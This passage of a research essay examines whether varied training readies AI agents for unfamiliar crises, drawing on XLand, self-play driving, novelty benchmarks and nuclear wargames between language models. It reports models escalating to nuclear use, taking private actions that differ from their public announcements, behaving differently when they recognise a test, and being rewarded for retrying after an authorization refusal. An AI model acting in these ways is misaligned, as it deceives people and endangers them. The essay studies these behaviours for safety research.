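Researchers can also hold back whole tasks. DeepMind's simulated world XLand generates three-dimensional landscapes, objects and goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents there on about 700,000 different games, some cooperative and some competitive. A goal might be to hold a purple cube while an opponent can't see it. Training favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time.

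The final agents earned some reward in every held-out task that a person could solve, and did well at hide-and-seek, tag and capture the flag without having trained on them. Some of their behaviour was quite general, such as often trying things in an unfamiliar task until the situation matched their goal, then stopping. But earning some reward is a low standard. Each agent also received a description of its goal at the start, and in a crisis it would have no such description of another government's goals.

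XLand's successor also hid some of the rules. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), objects can transform when they touch. For example, two objects might combine into a third that the player needs. The agent, AdA, may have to discover these rules by experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them. After training on a vast range of tasks, AdA adapted to held-out ones about as quickly as people did, without further change to its network.

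AdA's results on held-out rules are the best evidence that varied training can prepare an agent for new rules. The agent tried combinations of objects, remembered the results and used them in later attempts. However, the held-out rules came from the same generator as the training rules, and the world reset before each new attempt, which is impossible in a crisis.

### Drivers with hidden goals

Road users have different destinations, but they all want to avoid a crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a study from Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each road user had a random size, random destinations and random weights for how much collisions, red lights, comfort and staying in lane counted in its reward. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a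 few drove against the traffic. No road user could see another's goals or weights, so the network had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

The road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days of training, without any human driving data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks with different maps and other cars run by different software. It beat the previous best result on all three, though the competing systems had been designed or trained for those tests. In 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them.

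Copies of the policy also drove among each other, with one incident per 3 million kilometres. This is weaker evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar drivers, because every vehicle used the same network with its weights set for safety. The benchmarks are better evidence, but they had no human drivers responding to the policy's actions. The other cars followed fairly simple rules, and many of the pedestrians did not react at all.

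Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach using a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their two networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on much less driving. The table gives scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Tartu, simpler network | Tartu, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
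| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax, recorded traffic | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

Gigaflow's lead in CARLA, a driving simulator, comes partly from training on CARLA's maps, which were new to the Tartu policies. Many of the Tartu policies' penalties also came from differences between the rules in training and in CARLA. For example, their training had not rewarded stopping at stop signs, but CARLA penalizes running them.

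The most interesting failures involved other drivers. When the policy pulled out to pass a car and met oncoming traffic, both vehicles sometimes braked and stayed stopped because neither would make way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too heavily on others to cooperate. They also set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines changed the result in only one case. The copies of the policy had developed their own convention for right of way, which was safe among themselves but could be dangerous around people who follow the signs.

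Later researchers have pointed to similar limits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and uses a model of human driving to keep their behaviour close to that of human drivers. *SHRED* (2026) notes that all of Gigaflow's road users moved according to the same physical model and received their goals in the same way, so its pedestrians differed less from cars than real pedestrians do. The skills do not seem confined to simulation, since *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that they carried over to real-world camera images after a small adjustment to the part of the system that interprets the images.

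A crisis simulator could directly borrow Gigaflow's idea of varying what the other road users want. It could draw each government's fear of war, need for prestige and patience at random and hide these traits from the agent. But Gigaflow's drivers all wanted to reach a destination, and none could gain by causing a crash or by pretending to be cautious.

### Rules that change without warning

In all these tests, the agent meets something new at the start of an episode. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, for which Chadwick and colleagues studied their fighter jet, tested what happens when the world changes partway through. A typical trial is a series of games. The first few follow the usual rules, and then the evaluators introduce a change at a point the agent doesn't know. The change lasts for the rest of the series.

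Evaluators score how well an agent detects a change separately from how well it recovers. A detection is correct if the agent reports the change after it happens, without an earlier false alarm. Evaluators also count how many games the agent takes to detect the change. For recovery, they compare the agent's results after the change with the normal results of a standard agent. In some trials they tell the agent that something has changed, which shows whether a poor result comes from failing to notice or from failing to adapt.

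Detecting a rule change is difficult when luck plays a large part. Suppose an agent normally wins 50% of its games and a change cuts this to 30%. If it looks only at wins and losses, it needs about 50 games to have a 90% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An agent with an explicit model of the rules might need only one event, such as a player paying a rent that those rules do not allow.

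One of the programme's test games was Monopoly, which has several players, dice and trades. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an agent that represents the rules as logical statements. It compares what happens with what it predicted from those statements, revises them when the predictions are wrong, and plans again. Outside evaluators changed the game's rules and the actions available to the agent, and it had high rates of both detecting the changes and recovering from them.

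*NovGrid* tests how well agents that keep learning adapt when the rules change. An agent first masters a small grid world in which, for example, a yellow key opens a door. The experimenter then changes which key works, how many keys the door needs or how far a step carries the agent. The scores measure how far performance drops immediately, how long the agent takes to recover and how well it eventually performs. Ordinary reinforcement learning recovers slowly because it has to overwrite habits that used to earn rewards. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2023) added a model made of explicit rules that the agent can revise after a single surprising event. The agent practised in the revised model and recovered with less experience in the actual environment than agents that used only neural networks.

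*NovPhy* changes the physics or objects in a game like Angry Birds. Human players did far better than the artificial agents, and adapted faster than the agents that adapted at all. Some agents that were good at the normal game did much worse after a change. The agents date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap may be a different size now.

The successful agents in Monopoly and the grid world kept a description of how the world should work, noticed when it failed and corrected it, rather than relying on practice with many rule changes. This suggests that varied training is only one way to prepare for new rules, and perhaps not the most efficient when someone can write the old rules down. Nobody can write down the rules of a crisis as precisely. A government that suddenly recalls its ambassador breaks no logical rule, and an agent might have to decide from this one ambiguous event whether the government's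 aims have changed.

### New values, new strategies and new rules

Varied training helped most reliably when agents faced new parameter values. Sisask and colleagues' policies made no meaningful progress in the CARLA driving simulator until the team varied the simulated car's response to its controls during training, by only 10% in each direction. The policies could then drive in CARLA, though not well.

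There is good evidence that training against a varied population prepares agents for new strategies, but the benefit depends on which partners the population contains. Agents that practiced with partners of different skill levels worked better with strangers, including people. Training with three or four clearly different partners worked better than training with a larger group that shared the same habit. An agent that does well with most strangers may still score zero with one of them, and in a crisis that one might be a neighboring government.

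How well agents handle new rules depends on where the rules come from. AdA handled unfamiliar rules from a generator it had practised on extensively. When a change fell outside an agent's training, ordinary learning was slow, and agents with explicit models did better. Even those agents needed time to observe the change and a way to survive their first mistakes.

The experimenters devised what was new in all of these tests. They wrote the scripted chefs, the XLand generator and the changes to Monopoly, just as DeepMind chose the 17 strategies for AlphaStar's validation agents. The human participants in Overcooked could behave as they liked, but the agent already knew the kitchen and the scoring system. To get a useful score, a researcher also has to choose a change that the simulator can represent and that some good response can overcome. In a real crisis, another party may choose a change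 that nobody has thought of before, and may choose it because the agent's side has no good response.

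## Language-model agents in varied training and in simulated crises

A language model is a large neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. It can act as an agent when a program connects it to a game or other software. The agents that played Go or Overcooked were trained on little or nothing outside those games, but a language model's training text includes accounts of blockades, ultimatums and the Cuban Missile Crisis, along with Schelling's theory of threats.

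A language model may contain useful information about events that a simulator's designers left out. For example, if a third government began escorting merchant ships through a blockade, the model could draw on descriptions of similar cases.

Developers of the leading models do not publish their training text, so outsiders can't check how often it describes a given kind of crisis or how often those crises end in war. This makes held-out tests hard to interpret, since a researcher who invents a crisis can't rule out that some novel or published exercise had the same plot. The text also describes other people's choices and gives the model no feedback on its own. Reinforcement learning can supply that feedback, and a few groups have tested whether varying it helps.

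### Practice against several opponents

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained a small language model on tic-tac-toe and on Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards. The model plays three games in a row against the same opponent, and nobody tells it what kind of opponent this is. After each game it writes a short note about its mistakes, which it can read during the next one. The reward for game n is

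Rₙ = R(τₙ) − R(τₙ₋₁),

where R(τₙ) is the score in that game and the score before the first game counts as zero. Over three games, these rewards add up to the score in the third game alone. The model can therefore afford to lose the first two if it learns enough from them to win the last.

In tic-tac-toe, the training opponents were a search program, players with favourite patterns of moves, and a random player. The trained model won 67.2% of its final games against the search program, and a version trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better. But against a stronger setting of the search program, where a draw is the best realistic result, the model trained against several opponents learned to draw every game, and did so sooner than the single-opponent version.

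The mixture of opponents also mattered. When Yang and colleagues gave more weight to opponents with favourite patterns, the win rate fell from 67.2% to 57.8%. They take this as evidence for a balanced population, but a simpler explanation is that the agent trained on the other mixture had less practice against the search program, which was the test opponent and made up half of the balanced mixture.

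The learning algorithm judges a move by comparing the game's result with the average for a group of games. In a further test, the win rate was 67.2% when every game in a group had the same type of opponent and 54.7% when groups mixed types. Beating a random player is easy, so a mixed average is a poor baseline for judging how well the model played. Developers who add varied opponents may also have to change the learning algorithm.

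These games are very small, and the held-out opponent was a stronger version of a familiar one, which is closer to a new value of a familiar parameter than to a new strategy. The same method's results in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, show more clearly how performance changes outside the training range. After training only on two-box puzzles, the model solved 77.3% of puzzles with two boxes, 91.4% with one and 46.1% with three.

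Self-play on simple games may also teach a language model habits that are useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Kuhn poker against copies of itself, and its scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning improved. Working out the expected value of a bet is useful in many problems, and would probably help in a crisis too. But mathematics problems don't involve an opponent who might bluff, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat an unfamiliar government.

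### Randomized faults in software tools

Domain randomization has a counterpart for language models that operate other software, for example to search a database or book a flight. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected 22 types of fault that occur in such work and sorted them into four groups:

- The text that the agent reads may contain typing errors or unusual wording.
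- The list of tools may include a second tool with the same name or a similar function.
- The descriptions that help the agent choose a tool may be misleading about cost or speed.
- A tool may time out or return an error when the agent uses it.

Across 21 models, faults in the text cut accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading descriptions cut it by roughly 40% and errors from the tools by roughly 30%. Larger models were not reliably more robust to these problems.

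Zhou and colleagues then took an existing training method for a model with 3 billion parameters and replaced about 4,000 clean examples with faulty ones from the first three groups. They left out the fourth group because a fixed set of examples can't show how a tool responds to what the agent does. They expected no improvement on errors from that group, but the new training closed about 27% of the gap between accuracy with and without those errors. If the errors had cut a model's accuracy from 64% to 34%, closing 27% of the gap would bring it back to about 42%. Accuracy on clean tasks hardly changed, at 64.3% compared with 63.8% for the original training.

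This is better evidence of transfer than the tic-tac-toe result, because the agent improved on a class of fault it had never practised with. But the test was easy for an agent that keeps trying, because the error always occurred on the agent's first tool call and the agent earned full credit if it then made the correct call. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more persistent.

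Persistence is not always sensible. One of the errors in the test was a notice that the agent lacked authorization, and the scoring rewarded a retry there too. In a crisis, an agent that keeps repeating a proposal after another government has refused it could make matters worse. Behaviour carried over from training can be wrong for the new situation, as when the CoinRun agent kept running to the right.

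### Training on cases and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways to make older versions of the Claude language model behave well in unfamiliar situations. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour, apparently because it had learned only how to act in that kind of story.

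Other training looked much less like the test and generalized better. In one version, the model practised advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on the fictional dilemmas in the test then fell to about zero, although the training had never made it face a dilemma itself. It also helped to train the model on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

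The failure of training on near copies of the test gives some support to teaching principles instead of adding more cases. Similarly, a Go agent that practised against many versions of the cyclic attack still lost to the next version. The agents that recovered fastest from rule changes in Monopoly and in grid worlds also worked from explicit general statements.

But the advice training also consisted of cases, since each dilemma was a concrete situation. Good advice includes reasons, so the training changed both the situations and the amount of explanation. A cleaner comparison would keep the dilemmas fixed and change only whether the answers include reasons. The results more firmly support the warning that a model may learn less from a thousand variations on one story than from a smaller number of different stories that include the reasoning.

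A principle also has to work against someone who knows about it. The people in the ethical dilemmas don't study the model and adjust their behaviour. A rival government could, and if it learned that an agent always makes concessions to avoid violence, it could demand more of them. Teaching the agent when to stop conceding would take either very good principles or practice with opponents who test them.

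### Nuclear crises between language models

In an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), language models controlled eight nations. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), all five models tested escalated in some form, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful alternatives. GPT-4-Base escalated more than the others. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the kinds of answers that people rate highly. That training may therefore restrain tendencies that a model picks up from text, although a single model is weak evidence. Much more capable models have since replaced all five.

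Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate simulation with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The models took the parts of leaders of two nuclear-armed states, in scenarios such as a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival or a test of an alliance. Every turn had the same steps:

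1. The model assesses the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
3. It announces an action in public and chooses an action in private. The two may differ.

Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulator occasionally replaces a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knows it was an accident.

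Each model announced its actions separately from taking them, so its honesty could be measured. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At the next level up, where nuclear signals and the first nuclear strikes begin, its actions went beyond what it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall.

Each percentage in the table is out of a model's 14 appearances, which include both sides of the game it played against a copy of itself. The wins do not include that game.

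| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in almost every game. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

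Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Winning these games is a poor sign of good judgment if the standard is avoiding disaster. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against other models, largely by being the first to move to very high levels of threat. Under the same condition, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and used nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances. Its restraint put it at a disadvantage because opponents noticed it and pushed further.

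In simulated crises with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons every time. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have judged it far safer than it was. Payne therefore argues that tests should vary time pressure as well as scenarios and opponents. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the difference in behavior.

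The other models failed to predict this change. In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and at one point announced a much stronger action than it took. Gemini cited this gap between what GPT-5.2 said and did, and forecast a conventional offensive for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini remarked that its opponent's false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

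These failures show a limit of broad knowledge. Gemini could describe the danger, presumably because its training text contains many accounts of surprise attacks, yet it based its forecast on the opponent's recent behaviour. Payne is unsure whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation, but the effect on an opponent that learns from experience is the same either way.

### Model, prompt or game design

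It is still unclear why the models escalated. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises wind down. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, leans the same way. She told Politico that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", as reported by The Decoder. The explanation is plausible because a peaceful outcome often leaves less to write about, but testing it directly would require access to the training text.

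League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a different explanation. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and ran three versions of the game:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Both sides set their own agendas | Nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
| The same, with new tactical nuclear weapons for Red | No war and no demonstrations |
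| Red has the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

War followed when Red was given a goal, but not when it was given more weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the model's disposition. However, they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot decide between the two explanations from their results. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they do not know which difference mattered. Players set their own goals in the first two versions, and in every version they described their moves freely, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu.

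Payne's games give some support to their view. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so no compromise could count as a success for both sides. Some prompts also pushed toward aggression. In one, the player leading a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted this as a reason to attack. Payne offers two other explanations for the lack of concessions. Models may learn escalation more easily than surrender during training, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

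*Age of LLM* (2026) gives a cautionary example from another strategy game. Its researchers first interpreted one pattern of behaviour as a failure of deterrence. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that the game's rules, under which missile launches resolve in secret, largely produced the pattern.

The language of a prompt can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a fictional nuclear power in a conflict with a rival that has no nuclear weapons. The researchers script nine rounds of escalation and let the model choose only in the tenth, so its choices can't have caused the escalation. They vary only the language of the prompt. The full title ends with "Try Asking It in Japanese", so the language evidently made a difference.

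A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states in its title. This problem affects every experiment here, because Payne's leaders and League and Dawson's Red and Blue existed only in prompts that a capable model could probably recognize as an exercise.

The explanations can all be partly right. Payne's three models played under the same rules, and Claude threatened strategic strikes more than twice as often as Gemini, so the model matters. League and Dawson's third version suggests that the objective matters too, and an explicit objective might bring out the patterns of escalation in the training text.

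Larger experiments could separate these causes, as ablations separated the effects of the parts of AlphaStar's league. A researcher could run the same crisis with different models, with and without a fixed objective, and with moves chosen from a menu or freely. If models used nuclear weapons in 30% of games under one condition and 60% under another, each condition would need about 42 games, twice as many as Payne played in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. League and Dawson call for this kind of systematic work. Language models make it practical, since nobody has to gather officials for every game.

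### Wargames as stress tests

People argued over the use of computers in wargames long before language models existed. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 1979 warning by Brewer and Blair that simulated crisis decisions could mislead policymakers, because computers can't capture the complexity of real decisions. It also cites a 2021 study by Emery, in which computer assistance made human players both more rational and more likely to use nuclear weapons.

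Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that language models are poor substitutes for human players. People hold grudges, forget things, and care about the survival of the governments they represent, while a language model treats the game as a task with a best answer. Payne mentions earlier research with similar implications, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. If so, a developer who asks one model to play twenty different governments may get opponents that vary much less than their labels suggest.

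Cohen's objection is strongest when the model stands in for a human leader, and weaker when the model is what the wargame is testing. If governments will use language models as advisers, as League and Dawson expect, the organizers need to know when a model makes decisions unlike a human's.

In an open-ended wargame, a player describes an action in ordinary language and an adjudicator decides what happens. A player could therefore bring in a third government or propose a treaty that no designer had considered. The tests in earlier sections, such as Go, StarCraft and Overcooked, allow only the moves that their programmers included. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified games by how much creativity they allow players and adjudicators, and how much novelty they give observers. Payne's simulation is toward the closed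 end of this range because it uses a menu of 30 options, while League and Dawson's is closer to the open end because it allows a free choice of moves.

The imagination of the players and the adjudicator limits how useful this freedom is. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that when language models fill these roles, their output determines both what each side attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin lists five ways such games can fail, including a "failure of strategic imagination".

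Every simulator so far is limited by the model that runs it. If the same model plays both governments and judges the results, a plan the model never generates will not appear in the game unless a human player proposes it. Even then, the model may rule that the plan fails because nothing similar worked in its training text. Self-play did not expose KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups because both copies shared it. A wargame between copies of one language model could likewise fail to expose that model's blind spots. Using different models would help somewhat, but they were probably trained on much of the same text.

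Matlin concludes that no wargame with language models should inform military plans, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Until such a case exists, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test agents that might influence decisions.

The reasoning is similar to that for attacks on frozen agents. A disaster in a wargame shows that an agent can fail, and developers can study how it happened. A run of games without disaster shows much less. If an agent gets through 20 games safely, its true rate of disaster could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 safe games, and even then it would apply only to crises and opponents like those in the games.

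League and Dawson's third version led to nuclear war, but a few runs of a wargame cannot show whether the agent has a dangerous tendency or whether Red's instructions left it little alternative. Developers could repeat the game with a different objective or adjudicator. If the agent still starts a war, the agent itself is more likely to be at fault.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained language-model agents on varied crises and then tested them on crises of a different kind. Research so far has examined varied training and simulated crises separately. Yang and colleagues trained agents against varied opponents in tic-tac-toe and three-card poker. Payne, as well as League and Dawson, tested models in simulated crises without training them further.

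*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) comes closest. It describes SANDKASTEN-I, a model with about 30 billion parameters, trained partly on transcripts of 2,847 wargames from the US Army, NATO, military colleges and commercial organizers. These wargames cover a far greater variety of crises than any simulator in the earlier sections. But in the first and longest phase of training, the model learned to predict the transcripts and the state of the game. This taught it what players usually did, without letting it make decisions and see how they turned out.

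Its researchers report that the opponents it generates are 85% realistic when compared with known doctrine, and that 12% of scenarios include a strategic surprise. The realism figure measures resemblance to what is already known, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a rival that abandons its doctrine.

The missing experiment could start with three copies of one language model. The first would practise on many variations of a single kind of crisis, such as a border dispute. The second would play the same number of games spread across several kinds, including blockades, alliance disputes and arms races. The third would get no extra training. All three would then face a kind of crisis that neither training set included. If the second copy avoided disaster more often than the first, the breadth of its training would be the likely reason, because both had the same amount of practice.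 A fourth copy could study the same crises as the second, along with written reasons for good decisions, to test the idea behind *Teaching Claude Why* in this setting.

Existing tests could supply some of the held-out crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons, efforts to prevent it, and arms control, so a researcher could train on some of these areas and test on the others. Different people should design the training and test crises, because a single team may build the same assumptions about what governments want into both. The test would also need opponents that can propose moves in their own words, and some that have watched the agent play before.

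The undocumented training text would still complicate the comparison, because all three copies would have been trained on accounts of many crises before the experiment began. A small difference between them might mean only that the extra practice added little to what they had already learned. Researchers could reduce the problem by inventing states with unusual interests and weapons that have no historical counterpart. But the further the scenarios depart from history, the less evidence researchers have about how a government in that position would behave.

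## Historical crises compared with what training could have included

Records of real crises show what other parties actually did, which an invented scenario can't. They can also be used to test coverage, by asking whether a simulator built the day before a crisis, using only what people knew at the time, could have included the new value, strategy or rules that made the crisis unfamiliar.

### Torpedoes in shallow water

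On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii with bombs and torpedoes. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft sinks before it levels out, so in shallow water it may hit the bottom. In a February 1941 letter, the Chief of Naval Operations told the Pacific Fleet to assume that torpedo attacks from aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water (*Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep, so he saw little need for nets to protect the ships, and the admirals in Hawaii agreed.

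The Navy soon had reason to doubt this figure. According to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum, British aircraft had already torpedoed Italian ships at Taranto in 60 to 75 feet of water, and in June the Navy warned in another letter, published by the Hart Inquiry, that attacks could succeed in less than 75 feet. It was unclear what this meant for a harbour as shallow as Pearl Harbor. After the attack, the US Navy found that the Japanese torpedoes had large wooden tail fins, which let them work in shallow water.

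The defenders already knew that torpedoes needed a minimum depth of water, and only the value was new. A designer could have included it in training without knowing about the fins, but only by choosing a wide enough range. If the minimum depth had varied by a quarter in each direction, from about 56 to 94 feet, torpedoes would never have worked in 45 feet of water. If it had varied evenly from 30 to 150 feet, they would have worked at that depth in one training episode out of eight, and an agent would have had a reason to install nets.

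In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested why planners choose narrow ranges. He wrote that they tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A possibility they have never examined looks strange to them, so they think it unlikely and don't examine it.

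### Signals to a submarine

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the US Navy blockaded Cuba and hunted for Soviet submarines nearby. On 24 October it issued a procedure for making them surface, in which its ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals". The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington, the submarine commanders said decades later that they had never received it. The Navy did not know that each of the four submarines carried a nuclear torpedo, or that the captains had spoken instructions to use it if an attack holed the hull.

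Witnesses disagree about what happened on the submarine B-59 on 27 October. Vadim Orlov, who led its radio intercept group, describes about four hours under water in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* (2002), with charges exploding beside the hull, temperatures of 45 to 60 °C and officers fainting from bad air. In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted that war might already have started. After consulting two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, Savitsky surfaced instead.

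In Arkhipov's account, published in English by the National Security Archive (2022), the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. He said US aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and fired cannon past it. The light blinded Savitsky, who could have dived and used his weapons, believing he was under attack. Arkhipov never mentioned the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Meanwhile, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

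An American designer working on 26 October would have known the procedure and could have included episodes in which the message about it never arrived. The nuclear torpedo is harder to classify. It gave the submarine a move the Americans did not know about, so for them it was a new rule. But a cautious designer might still have given some simulated submarines a nuclear weapon, since the crisis was already about hidden Soviet missiles. An agent trained in that simulator could have learned that "harmless" explosives carried a serious risk.

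### A satellite's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when its computers reported a nuclear launch from the United States. The system analysed satellite data and was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to react (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Petrov trusted his intuition and called it a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a missile launch.

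Petrov had to decide whether the United States had attacked, but no other party had done anything, so this was not strategic novelty. A designer could easily have included false alarms in training without thinking of sunlit clouds as a cause. Adding random noise to every reading would not have been enough, because the system's warning was clear and consistent but wrong.

The designer would also have had to decide how often alarms were false. Suppose the system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm a year, and that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. An alarm then has about a 0.4% chance of being real. An agent trained in a simulator where half of all alarms are real would learn to take them far too seriously.

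Political tension affects how likely an alarm is to be real. *Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today, 2016) notes that Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. If tension raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would have about a 27% chance of being real. These figures are invented, and nobody knew the true ones in 1983.

### A fleet sunk in ten minutes

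Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military wargame that combined computer simulation with live exercises, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. The American side, Blue, faced Red, a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led Red's forces. Blue issued an ultimatum whose demands included surrender. Van Riper expected an attack to follow, so he struck first with missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that 19 American ships sank, including an aircraft carrier, and that Van Riper said it took "five, maybe ten minutes".

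Van Riper planned around US strengths. Because Blue could intercept electronic messages, he sent sensitive ones by courier, and his control towers directed aircraft with flashing lights. These techniques were old, and the attack combined known moves into a new strategy. In his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary that described Red's pilots apparently training to hit a valuable US ship with several kinds of missile at once. The day before the attack, about two-thirds of his aircraft flew a rehearsal, and he saw no reaction from Blue.

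Van Riper lists small boats among several unusual weapons that "had minimal effects", although popular accounts emphasize swarms of speedboats and Zenko also describes them. Van Riper also reports a flaw in the simulation that prevented Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer recalculated the result without any hits from those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship, a cruiser. An automated adversary could exploit similar flaws, so developers have to check whether an attack would work outside the simulator.

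The organizers restored most of the sunken ships because an adjudicator had ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war, as Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. Real troops were also waiting to rehearse a landing in a 36-hour window, which they could not do without the fleet. After the restart, the organizers forbade Red to fire on certain transport aircraft, told it to leave air defences in the open and refused to let it use chemical weapons. Blue won, and the command that ran the game later admitted in its report that it had scripted the ending.

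It was reasonable to restore the ships so that the troops could practice, but it was a mistake to treat the rest of the exercise as a test of whether Blue's methods worked against an opponent who could act freely. A developer could make the same mistake by deleting every episode in which a trained adversary wins in an implausible way. Simulator errors will explain some of these wins, but others may be the most useful results of the training.

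### Trading programs that reacted to each other

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated it together. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes their report.

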